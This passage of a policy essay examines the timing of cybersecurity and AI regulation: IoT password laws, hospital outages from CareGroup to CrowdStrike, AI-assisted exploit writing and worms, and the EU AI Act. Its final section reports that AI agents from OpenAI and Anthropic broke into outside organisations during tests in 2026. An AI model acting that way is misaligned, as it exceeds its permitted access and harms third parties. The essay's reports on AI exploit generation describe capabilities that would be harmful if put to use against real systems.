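These reasons suggest that a password rule alone will achieve little, but they don't make a strong case against having one. The rule costs manufacturers little, and an inspector can check compliance by unpacking two cameras and comparing their passwords. It also carries little risk of lock-in. A manufacturer that replaces passwords with something better complies automatically, and if factory passwords ever stop mattering, the rule will do no harm. The original Mirai spread only through factory passwords, so a worldwide rule in 2010 would probably have stopped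 it or forced its creators to do considerably more work.

There is little evidence that the laws have changed anything. There seems to be no before-and-after count of factory passwords in California or Britain, and no reported penalty under SB 327. The Internet of Things Security Foundation, an industry body, found that the share of manufacturers with a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities rose from under 10 percent in 2018 to about 27 percent in 2022. The British duty had not yet taken effect, but manufacturers knew it was coming. The growth of attacks since 2016 doesn't show that the laws failed, because there are also far more devices, with faster connections.

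The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the complaint about single flaws, but critics say it asks for too much. The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €29 billion and that fewer incidents would save €180 billion or more a year. The savings are much harder to estimate than the cost. In 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to the 24-hour reports because they would give governments a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies or thieves would want. The final law lets authorities delay passing on a report in some cases. The reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to know who was right.

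### Could AI bring worms back?

Large worms became rarer partly because they became harder to write, and AI may reverse that. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that wipe or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They think the hardest part of making one is the "elite exploit", code that remotely takes over a widely used program with high privileges and without any action by the victim. NSA analysts reportedly took almost a year to produce the exploit that both WannaCry and NotPetya used. Both worms appeared within eleven weeks of its leak in April 2017.

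The study estimates marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing technology already poses. For each class of attacker, from hobbyists to the strongest states, it multiplies the chance that they can launch such a worm by the chance that they would want to. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and multiplying P by the likely damage gives the expected loss. Suppose there were only two classes, with chances of 10 and 20 percent. Then P is 28 percent. If AI raised the first class to 40 percent, P would be 52 percent, and for a worm that does $10 billion of damage the expected loss would rise by $2.4 billion a year. (These figures are invented to show the method.)

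The authors then asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write an elite exploit in three months. The scenario assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The median expert put the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 at 41 percent, about three and a half times the figure without such AI. The median forecaster said 15 percent, a threefold rise. The relative increases are more useful than the probabilities themselves, because only 21 people answered the first round, eight of them experts, and the authors consider some of the group's estimates of present-day losses implausibly high.

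When the survey began in July 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Those dates already look too late. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, did it 181 times. In June 2026 University of Toronto researchers showed that an AI-driven worm could spread through a simulated company network by choosing different flaws as it went. However, a specialist quoted in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (Goldman, 2026) noted that the targets were deliberately vulnerable and that real companies have defences.

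An AI-driven worm is now a known mechanism by the grades of evidence used for the earlier cases. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Most survey respondents thought safeguards on the models, or a four-month head start for trusted defenders, would lower the risk, but they disagreed about how much.

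A head start helps people write patches, but patches already existed when Code Red spread in 2001 and Slammer in 2003. Owners had not installed them, even though the first had been available for a month and the second for six. Mythos produced its first exploit for a newly patched Windows flaw 31 minutes after the patch came out. PCs that update themselves can install a patch within days or hours, but owners still have to update many cameras and routers themselves. The European requirement to turn on automatic updates by default, where the product allows it, does not apply until December 2027.

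## Hospital outages and the rules that followed

Hospitals have better reasons than most computer users to leave machines unpatched. A scanner may run for fifteen years on an operating system that the hospital's staff cannot update, and a restart at the wrong moment can interrupt an operation. An outage can also do more harm in a hospital than in most of the businesses that earlier worms disrupted. Four outages between 2002 and 2024 had quite different causes, and later binding rules fit some of those causes much better than others.

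### Ten hops in Boston

On 13 November 2002, a researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the main hospital of Boston's CareGroup, sent several gigabytes of data across the hospital's network. The network slowed, stopped, and then worked only intermittently for four days, although nobody had attacked it.

The switches that carry traffic around a building usually have spare links between them in case a cable fails. These links can form a loop, and basic Ethernet has no way to stop a message from circling it indefinitely. A method called spanning tree prevents this. The switches exchange small control messages, agree on one route between any two points and block the spare links. A control message ages by one step at each switch it passes, and a switch discards it once it is too old.

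The default settings assume that no two switches are more than seven hops (steps) apart. Parts of CareGroup's network were ten hops from the centre, according to an e-mail from its chief information officer, John Halamka, forwarded to a mailing list of network engineers in *Beth Israel Deaconess copes with a massive computer crash* (shyam, 2002). A switch that far out could miss the control messages, treat its main route as lost and reopen a blocked link, after which traffic could circulate endlessly.

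The first attempt at a repair made things worse. Berinato recounts in *All Systems Down* that technicians turned off parts of the network to find the fault, which forced the other switches to recalculate their routes and used up all their capacity. Engineers from Cisco, which made the equipment, could not use the failing network to inspect it, so they dialled in with old modems found in a closet. On Friday morning the hospital shut the whole system down and went back to paper, which many of its younger doctors had never used for prescriptions.

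Laboratory results that normally took 45 minutes took up to five hours. *Computer Crash* (Kilbridge, 2003), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said that the emergency room had stayed open, but Berinato cites state health department records showing that it closed for four hours on Thursday. Halamka later wrote that no patient came to harm. One woman in intensive care, whose treatment depended on the late results, survived.

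The hospital already knew that its network was weak. A consultant had told Halamka that he had a state-of-the-art network for 1996, and officials had approved an overhaul six weeks before the collapse. In *The CareGroup Network Outage* (2008), a post on his blog GeekDoctor, Halamka put the yearly network budget at $50,000 for a $2 billion organisation. He still blamed the failure mainly on his own ignorance of network design. The hospital planned to spend $3 million on a replacement and set up a board that met weekly to review every change, but no new law followed.

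### Conficker in the operating theatre

Microsoft released an emergency patch on 23 October 2008 for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers. Conficker appeared about four weeks later and used the flaw to spread. A second version, released at the end of December, also guessed administrators' passwords and travelled on USB sticks, so it could infect computers that had the patch.

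In Sheffield, an update restarted computers in an operating theatre during surgery in Christmas week. Managers responded by switching off automatic updates on all 8,000 of the hospitals' PCs, The Register reported in January 2009, and Conficker infected more than 800 of them. The patch against Conficker was already two months old, so this decision can't fully explain the infections. The managers made it just after an update had interrupted an operation, when they had not yet seen a worm do the same.

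In the United States, Conficker reached medical equipment. Rodney Joffe, a leader of the industry group fighting the worm, told a congressional subcommittee in May 2009 that his group had found it on at least 300 devices, all from one manufacturer, that doctors used to view MRI and CT scans. None of the devices should have been on the internet. When the group tried to get them cleaned, it heard that federal regulations required 90 days' notice before anyone could modify them.

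That was mostly a misunderstanding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, had published guidance in January 2005 on devices that contain ordinary commercial software. The agency told manufacturers that they were responsible for keeping the software secure, and that they usually did not need new approval for a patch that only closed a security hole.

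Both sides of the debate over early rules can cite this episode. An approval process designed to keep devices safe had discouraged people from repairing them, which is the kind of side effect that opponents of regulation warn about. Supporters can point out that the FDA had seen the problem coming four years earlier and had described the right remedy, but only in a nonbinding document.

### WannaCry

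Ransomware scrambles a victim's files and demands payment for the key. WannaCry was ransomware that spread as a worm through another flaw in Windows file sharing. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It badly affected the NHS, the English health service, though the NHS was not its target. The figures come from *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament.

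WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 mostly shut down e-mail and other systems as a precaution, or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general practices. Five hospitals diverted ambulances. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at about 19,500 by assuming the usual number of follow-up visits for each first appointment. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled.

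The trusts had received plenty of warnings.

- In 2014 the government told them to have "robust plans" for leaving Windows XP, which dated from 2001, by April 2015.
- In July 2016 two official reviews warned that cyber attacks could cut doctors off from patient records. The Department of Health published its formal reply in July 2017, two months after WannaCry.
- In October 2016 ransomware forced a trust in Lincolnshire to cancel 2,800 appointments.
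- In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw, and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent out alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April.

NHS Digital had also inspected 88 trusts by the day of the attack, and none had passed. It had no power to order them to improve, a weakness GAO had noted in CERT in 1989. The Department had no way of telling which trusts had acted on the alerts until 12 May, when officials asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch.

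The attack could have been much worse. WannaCry tried to contact a certain web address before locking a machine, and stopped if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until a security researcher registered it that evening, which worked much like the emergency stop in the Xerox worm. The National Audit Office could find no figure for the cost of the attack, but in October 2018 the Department estimated it at £92 million, including £72 million to restore systems afterwards.

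### Twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault crashes the whole computer. The company sends new detection rules several times a day to keep up with attackers.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule for its Falcon security software that used 21 pieces of input, although Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again at every restart, because Falcon loads early.

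CrowdStrike's review, published that August, found several failures behind the crash. The software that checked new rules also expected 21 inputs, so it passed the faulty one. Earlier rules had never used the last input, so the mismatch had gone unnoticed for months. The company also sent such rules to all its customers at once, including those who had chosen to run an older version of Falcon. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

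A team led by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had already been probing hospitals' internet-facing services at regular intervals. Their study in *JAMA Network Open* (2025) covered 2,232 American hospitals and found disruption at 759 of them, or 34 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that more than a fifth of the interrupted services were ones that patients or their carers use directly.

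CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether each hospital used its software, and that Microsoft's cloud service also had an outage that day. Both points are fair, and some of the 759 hospitals may have had outages for other reasons. The study probably missed some hospitals too, because a probe from outside can't detect a crashed computer at a nurse's desk.

A faulty security update had disrupted hospitals before the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. In April 2010 the security company McAfee sent out an update that mistook part of Windows XP for a virus and disabled the computers it was meant to protect. Hospitals in Rhode Island postponed planned operations and turned away emergency patients without severe injuries. McAfee's chief technology officer at the time was George Kurtz, who later co-founded CrowdStrike.

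### What is known about deaths

No official inquiry seems to have linked a death to any of the four outages. The NHS received no reports of patients harmed by WannaCry. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6 percent, but found no increase in deaths in emergency departments. The attack lasted less than a day, though, and the study could only have detected a fairly large effect.

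One study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored about seven points higher in 2017 on a mortality index, on which 100 normally means the expected number of deaths. WannaCry is very unlikely to be the cause. For one week to raise the year's deaths by 7 percent, more than four times the usual number of patients would have had to die that week, and somebody would have noticed. More likely, some hospitals had both weaker computer security and higher mortality for other reasons.

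Longer ransomware attacks provide better evidence. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, compiled a database of attacks on American health care from 2016 to 2021 and linked it to the records of Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It found 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients these hospitals treated fell by 17 to 25 percent.

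For deaths, they looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, since a hospital can't choose those patients in response to it. Patients who are in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than average, because a long stay is more likely to include that day. The researchers therefore compared them with patients discharged in the previous five weeks, and then made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked:

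effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here A is the share of patients who died in the attacked hospitals, and C is the share who died in the comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 stands for patients who were there on the day of the attack, and 0 for those who had left before it. Subtracting the second difference removes the ordinary gap in death rates between these two groups of patients.

The estimated increase in the death rate was 0.77 percentage points, or about eight extra deaths for every thousand patients. This falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.07). Compared with hospitals attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points. In the 31 attacks that press reports had linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, it was between 1.3 and 1.9 points. For Black patients, it was more than 2 points.

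The journal version, *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), puts the increase in deaths at 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Percentages like this can overstate the rise. The earlier version divided the extra deaths by the death rate of patients who had already left, which was between 3 and 4 percent. Patients in the hospital during the attack were sicker and would have had a higher death rate anyway, so the true proportional rise was smaller, and the number of extra deaths per thousand is the safer figure.

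They also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died in hospital may have been so ill that they would otherwise have died soon after leaving. But deaths are also more common over a longer period, which makes a small increase harder to detect. In 2023 the same researchers estimated in the health publication STAT that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That is a small number for six years, but it leaves out most younger people and everyone in private Medicare plans.

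An attack also affects nearby hospitals. In May 2021, ransomware disabled four Scripps Health hospitals in San Diego for about four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks during it at two nearby emergency departments that were working normally.

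| At the two nearby departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

Stroke patients did not wait longer for scans or treatment. The study had no comparison group, so changes in infections or injuries that spring could explain part of the increase, and it did not measure deaths. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of the research, describes a later study that measured survival after cardiac arrests outside hospital. At hospitals near an attacked one, the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. The drop is alarming, but the number of patients may have been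 small, since one survivor among 22 would give 4.5 percent. McGlave and her colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across all the attacks they studied, most of which were probably smaller than the one in San Diego.

Individual deaths are difficult to attribute to outages. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after ransomware at Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to go to another hospital. Prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In June 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death during the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company. Long outages of hospital computers very probably kill people. Nobody has shown that short ones do, so it would be wrong to apply the ransomware figures to the CrowdStrike outage, which many hospitals recovered from within a day.

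### From guidance to law

The FDA's 2005 guidance was advisory, as were its later documents on designing secure devices (2014) and maintaining them after sale (2016). Congress made much of this advice compulsory by adding section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in a spending law that President Biden signed on 29 December 2022. The section took effect on 29 March 2023 and applies to new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. To get one approved, a manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, supply patches on a regular schedule (sooner for critical flaws), and list the device's software components. The section does not apply to devices that the FDA had already approved, unless the manufacturer changes one enough to need a new approval.

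In the year or so after WannaCry, officials in England asked the board of every trust to confirm that it had acted on all 39 recent security alerts. The Department told trusts to replace unsupported software by April 2018, or at least to manage it actively. From that month, trusts also had to assess themselves every year against ten data security standards, which NHS England had put into its standard contract before the attack.

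The Network and Information Systems Regulations came into force on 10 May 2018. They require trusts to take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents, with fines of up to £17 million. Although they took effect after WannaCry, they implemented an EU directive that had passed ten months before the attack.

American hospitals also have to follow the Security Rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. Since April 2005, the rule has required them to keep electronic patient information available as well as confidential, and to have a plan for emergencies. But many of its requirements, including encryption and testing the emergency plan, are "addressable", which means a hospital can decline to follow them if it records a good reason.

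In January 2025, the health department proposed removing most of that freedom. Hospitals would have to separate parts of their networks, keep a network map, install critical patches within 15 days and have procedures for restoring vital systems within 72 hours. The department estimated the cost at $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in all. Hospital groups asked it to withdraw the proposal, which was still not final at the end of 2025. The department's target for a final version was May 2026. Hospitals would then have about eight months to comply, so even if the department met its target, the rule would not bind them until about January 2027.

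How long all this took depends on which failure starts the clock.

| Problem | First documented failure | Binding rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected medical devices, US | Conficker, spring 2009 | Section 524B, March 2023 | 14 years |
| Worms in hospital networks, England | Conficker in Sheffield, January 2009 | Network regulations, May 2018 | 9 years 4 months |
| Same, counted from WannaCry | May 2017 | Same | 2 days short of a year |
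| Ransomware in hospitals, US | Hollywood Presbyterian, Los Angeles, February 2016 | HIPAA update, January 2027 at the earliest | Nearly 11 years |
| Faulty security updates | McAfee, April 2010 | Apparently none | More than 16 years |

The dates in the second column are those of well-known cases, and earlier ones may well exist. The American device law took 18 years from the FDA's 2005 guidance, which described both the danger to devices and the remedy. The requirement barely changed in that time. Both the guidance and section 524B make manufacturers responsible for maintaining the software in their devices. A binding version in 2005 would not have put the wrong requirement into law, although its drafters could not have foreseen details such as the list of software components.

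### Which rule for which outage

A deadline for patches would have helped most against WannaCry. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the patch. Under the 15-day limit that the American health department later proposed, trusts would have had to install the patch by the end of March 2017, six weeks before the attack. Managing their firewalls properly would also have protected them, even without the patch.

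Section 524B suits cases like the scanners that Conficker infected in 2009, because the hospitals depended on a manufacturer to repair them. It would have done little for Sheffield, where the infected machines were ordinary PCs and the problem was a badly timed update. Sheffield needed a way to delay restarts in operating theatres while updating everything else.

The proposed HIPAA update might have prevented CareGroup's collapse, even though the collapse had nothing to do with patches or intruders. A current network map could have shown someone who knew the seven-hop limit that some switches were ten hops out. Dividing the network into separate parts is meant to contain an intruder, but it would also have contained the researcher's data. General duties like these can catch failures that nobody had in mind, but they also rely more on the skill of whoever carries them out.

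None of these rules would have stopped the CrowdStrike outage. Section 524B applies to makers of medical devices, and Falcon isn't a medical device. The NHS tells trusts to keep their security software up to date, and a hospital that followed this advice by running Falcon was exposed to the outage as a result. A 15-day deadline for patches would not have helped, since the faulty file arrived automatically within minutes. The HIPAA proposal would at best have shortened the outage, by requiring hospitals to prepare and test a recovery plan. Many hospitals still need to practice for outages. In Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*, managers at another Boston hospital group describe updating their procedures for working on paper, 24 years after Beth Israel Deaconess had to teach its interns to write paper prescriptions.

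A rule for suppliers could have prevented most of the damage by requiring them to send updates for software in the kernel to a small share of machines first and to wait before sending them to the rest. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 percent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company adopted staged releases voluntarily after the outage and gave customers more control over when they receive new detection rules.

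The drawback is that the other 99 percent of machines wait longer for protection. This matters more now that an AI model can produce a working exploit half an hour after a patch comes out. A rule would probably need an exception for attacks in progress, and suppliers would be tempted to use it often. Still, even an hour's wait would have been enough to reveal the fault in July 2024, because the machines crashed as soon as they loaded the file.

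### Old machines and thin budgets

Many people who work in hospitals would say that rules would do little for security, because the problem is old equipment and little money, and a law provides neither new scanners nor the staff to maintain them. Some of the evidence supports them. In May 2017, about 5 percent of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, including scanners with XP built in, which trusts could not update themselves and whose makers often gave poor support. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes rural American hospitals with few patients, rising costs and cuts in federal support. For such a hospital, paying a share of a $33 billion bill could mean closing a ward.

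But old equipment explains only a small part of WannaCry. Only a minority of the infected machines ran XP, and the patch for Windows 7 was free. Installing it took staff time, but NHS Digital found that trusts mostly failed to act because they did not see computer security as a risk to patients and overestimated how ready they were. The National Audit Office also found that the infected trusts tended to be larger than average. Some told its auditors that they had struggled to combine the computer systems of merged hospitals.

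Lack of money is also a weaker explanation for poor hospital security in the United States than it seems. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* compared 163 attacked hospitals with 4,368 others. The attacked hospitals had average operating revenue of $361 million, against $222 million for the rest, and 77 percent of them made a profit, against 70 percent of the rest. Criminals may prefer victims who can pay, so this doesn't prove that rich hospitals are less secure, but it does show that hospitals that can afford security don't always have it. CareGroup quickly found the money for a new network after its old one collapsed.

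Old equipment is also partly a result of missing rules. Until 2023 a manufacturer could sell an American hospital a new scanner without a plan for updating its software, and the hospital would use it for many years. Suppose scanners last 15 years and hospitals replace an equal share every year. A rule that took effect in spring 2009 would have covered about half of all scanners by the time of WannaCry and all of them by 2024. Section 524B has covered at most a quarter so far, and the real share is lower because manufacturers can still sell models that the FDA approved before March 2023.

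## The EU AI Act

The American law on medical devices came 18 years after officials first described the problem it addressed. The European Union moved much earlier on artificial intelligence. Its executive, the European Commission, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Opponents of early regulation often cite the Act as proof that early rules lock in the wrong requirements. The Act is the largest current test of that claim, but the part critics dislike most has not yet taken effect.

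### A law about uses

The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the current law, sets out four levels of risk.

- The Act bans a few practices outright. These include rating people by their social behaviour, and building facial recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet.
- High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams, and deciding who gets a loan or a public benefit. AI that keeps a product safe, such as a surgical robot, also counts.
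- Some systems need only a disclosure. A chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine.
- Everything else, which is most AI, carries no new duties.

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and assess each system before they sell it.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted this scheme badly because a program that can write a poem, rank job applicants or explain a prescription has no single intended use. Member governments had been discussing a clause on general-purpose AI since late 2021, but they and the European Parliament did not agree on a full set of duties for the underlying models until December 2023. The Act became law in June 2024 and came into force on 1 August. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most other governments had so far issued only ethics guidelines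 and recommendations.

Since 2 August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models have had to document them, summarise the training data and follow a copyright policy. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

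This history supports the critics. Within 19 months of the original proposal, the most important kind of AI was one it didn't cover. If the EU had passed the proposal in a year, it would have had to reopen a new law. It avoided this by accident, because its lawmaking is slow. But the proposal was more incomplete than wrong. Companies still use AI to sort job applications, and the rules for that did not become obsolete when chatbots arrived.

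### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, and Parliament and the member governments agreed within eight months. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
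|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those makers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
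| High-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 the bans and the model rules apply, but the high-risk rules do not. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and that many countries had not set up supervisory authorities. Together these delays had made the burden "heavier than expected". The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to decide in a year whether to postpone the rules once more.

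The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery to the law on machine safety, reduced the paperwork for smaller companies, and weakened a duty to train staff to use AI. It put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Few people liked the result. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider simplification programme too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's high-risk rules excessive, called the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo (2026) writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels had only bought itself more time. That is largely right about the high-risk rules, because most companies will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 that they would have faced in August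 2026.

### Ten trillion trillion trillion, minus a few zeros

Lawmakers wanted to place the strictest duties on the most capable models, but in 2023 there was no agreed test of capability, so they used the amount of training computation as a stand-in. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

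The usual estimate for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For every token, each parameter requires about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 fall on either side of the line:

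- 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold
- 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10^25, above it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let companies estimate training compute with this formula or from the number of chips, their speed and their running time. Either way, a company can tell before training begins whether it will exceed the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds for this reason and because tests of a finished model cannot cover every danger. A threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford that much computing.

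The amount of computing used to train a model becomes a less accurate measure of its capability every year. In December 2024 Meta released an improved model with 70 billion parameters and said it performed about as well as its model with 405 billion. By the formula, the smaller model is below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, while the larger is at nearly four times the threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held since the Act came into force 28 months ago, developers can now match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 9 × 10^23. The estimate is based on language models up to 2023, so it is only a rough guide.

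Specialised models can also be dangerous when trained with less computing power. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 should face the stricter duties anyway.

Computing done after a model's release doesn't count toward the Act's threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to write one token. If a user has it attempt a problem 1,000 times and keep the best answer, it does 1,000 times the work and may solve problems it would fail on a single try, but its official training figure stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the threshold doesn't address such use. It cites a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to build a very capable model below the threshold: using more computing at the time of use, fine-tuning a smaller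 existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding an existing model. The Act's preamble does count fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, according to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, so some of these gaps are narrower than they look. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes is true of both European and American thresholds.

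That paper also describes a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26, the number used in President Biden's since-revoked 2023 order on AI and in California's law on frontier models. This would exempt Meta's larger model from the strict duties but would still not cover ESM3. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover more small models but also a great many harmless ones, so no single threshold can correct both mistakes.

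The Act allows exceptions in both directions. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using a list of criteria of which only one concerns computing (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). The threshold is therefore a first filter, and if it becomes outdated, the result will mostly be unnecessary testing or missed models.

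### How officials can revise it

The Commission can change some parts of the Act through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for longer. It can update the compute threshold this way, and add or remove high-risk uses within the eight areas already listed. Adding a ban requires new legislation. In the official text of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. Article 51 requires the Commission to revise the number "when necessary", but gives no formula or date.

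Much of the technical detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet their duties. Most large developers signed it, though Meta refused. A code is easier to rewrite than a statute, but vagueness can make it less useful. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the code for requiring companies to define levels of risk and limits on what they will accept without giving them enough guidance on how to turn these into working safeguards.

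The third method is scheduled review. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to review the lists of bans and high-risk uses every year, the areas on the high-risk list by August 2028, the whole Act by August 2029, and its enforcement by August 2031.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly report, came almost 22 months after the Act took effect. Commission staff sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database of news reports. Almost half were outside the Act or already covered by other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 30 percent, or some 1,100 incidents, deserved a closer look, and roughly two-thirds of those concerned banned practices or similar ones.

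The main gap was sexual deepfakes. The Act banned AI that manipulates people into harming themselves, but this did not cover programs that undress people in photographs, because they do not manipulate the victim. Most member governments that took part in the consultation had seen no need for new bans, but the Omnibus added one, which took effect three days ago. It applies to systems made to produce such images, and to any others that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies can choose the safeguards, so the rule should still work as techniques change.

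The Commission's finding of only one clear gap deserves some caution, because the Commission was reviewing its own law and used an incomplete, unverified database. But the record doesn't look much like lock-in. The EU postponed large parts of the Act before they took effect and added a ban it had missed. The power to update the threshold, which was designed for quick changes, has been the EU's slowest tool so far.

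### Costs and misfits

In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000, plus up to €7,500 to verify compliance. There seems to be no official figure for how much higher the cost has been. Some of it came from uncertainty. A company preparing for the August 2026 deadline had to guess what the missing standards would require, then learned in July that it had another 16 months to comply.

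*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports the legal scholar Martin Ebers's criticism that the Act's risk categories are predefined and inflexible, and that companies largely certify themselves. It adds that no major framework, including the Act, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. As with the Orange Book, companies may produce documents and procedures without making their products much safer.

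A fixed list also catches harmless systems. The Omnibus amended the Act two years later to clarify that AI used in a product only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

### The first serious incidents

Defenders of the Act can point to the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced this in October and said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models.

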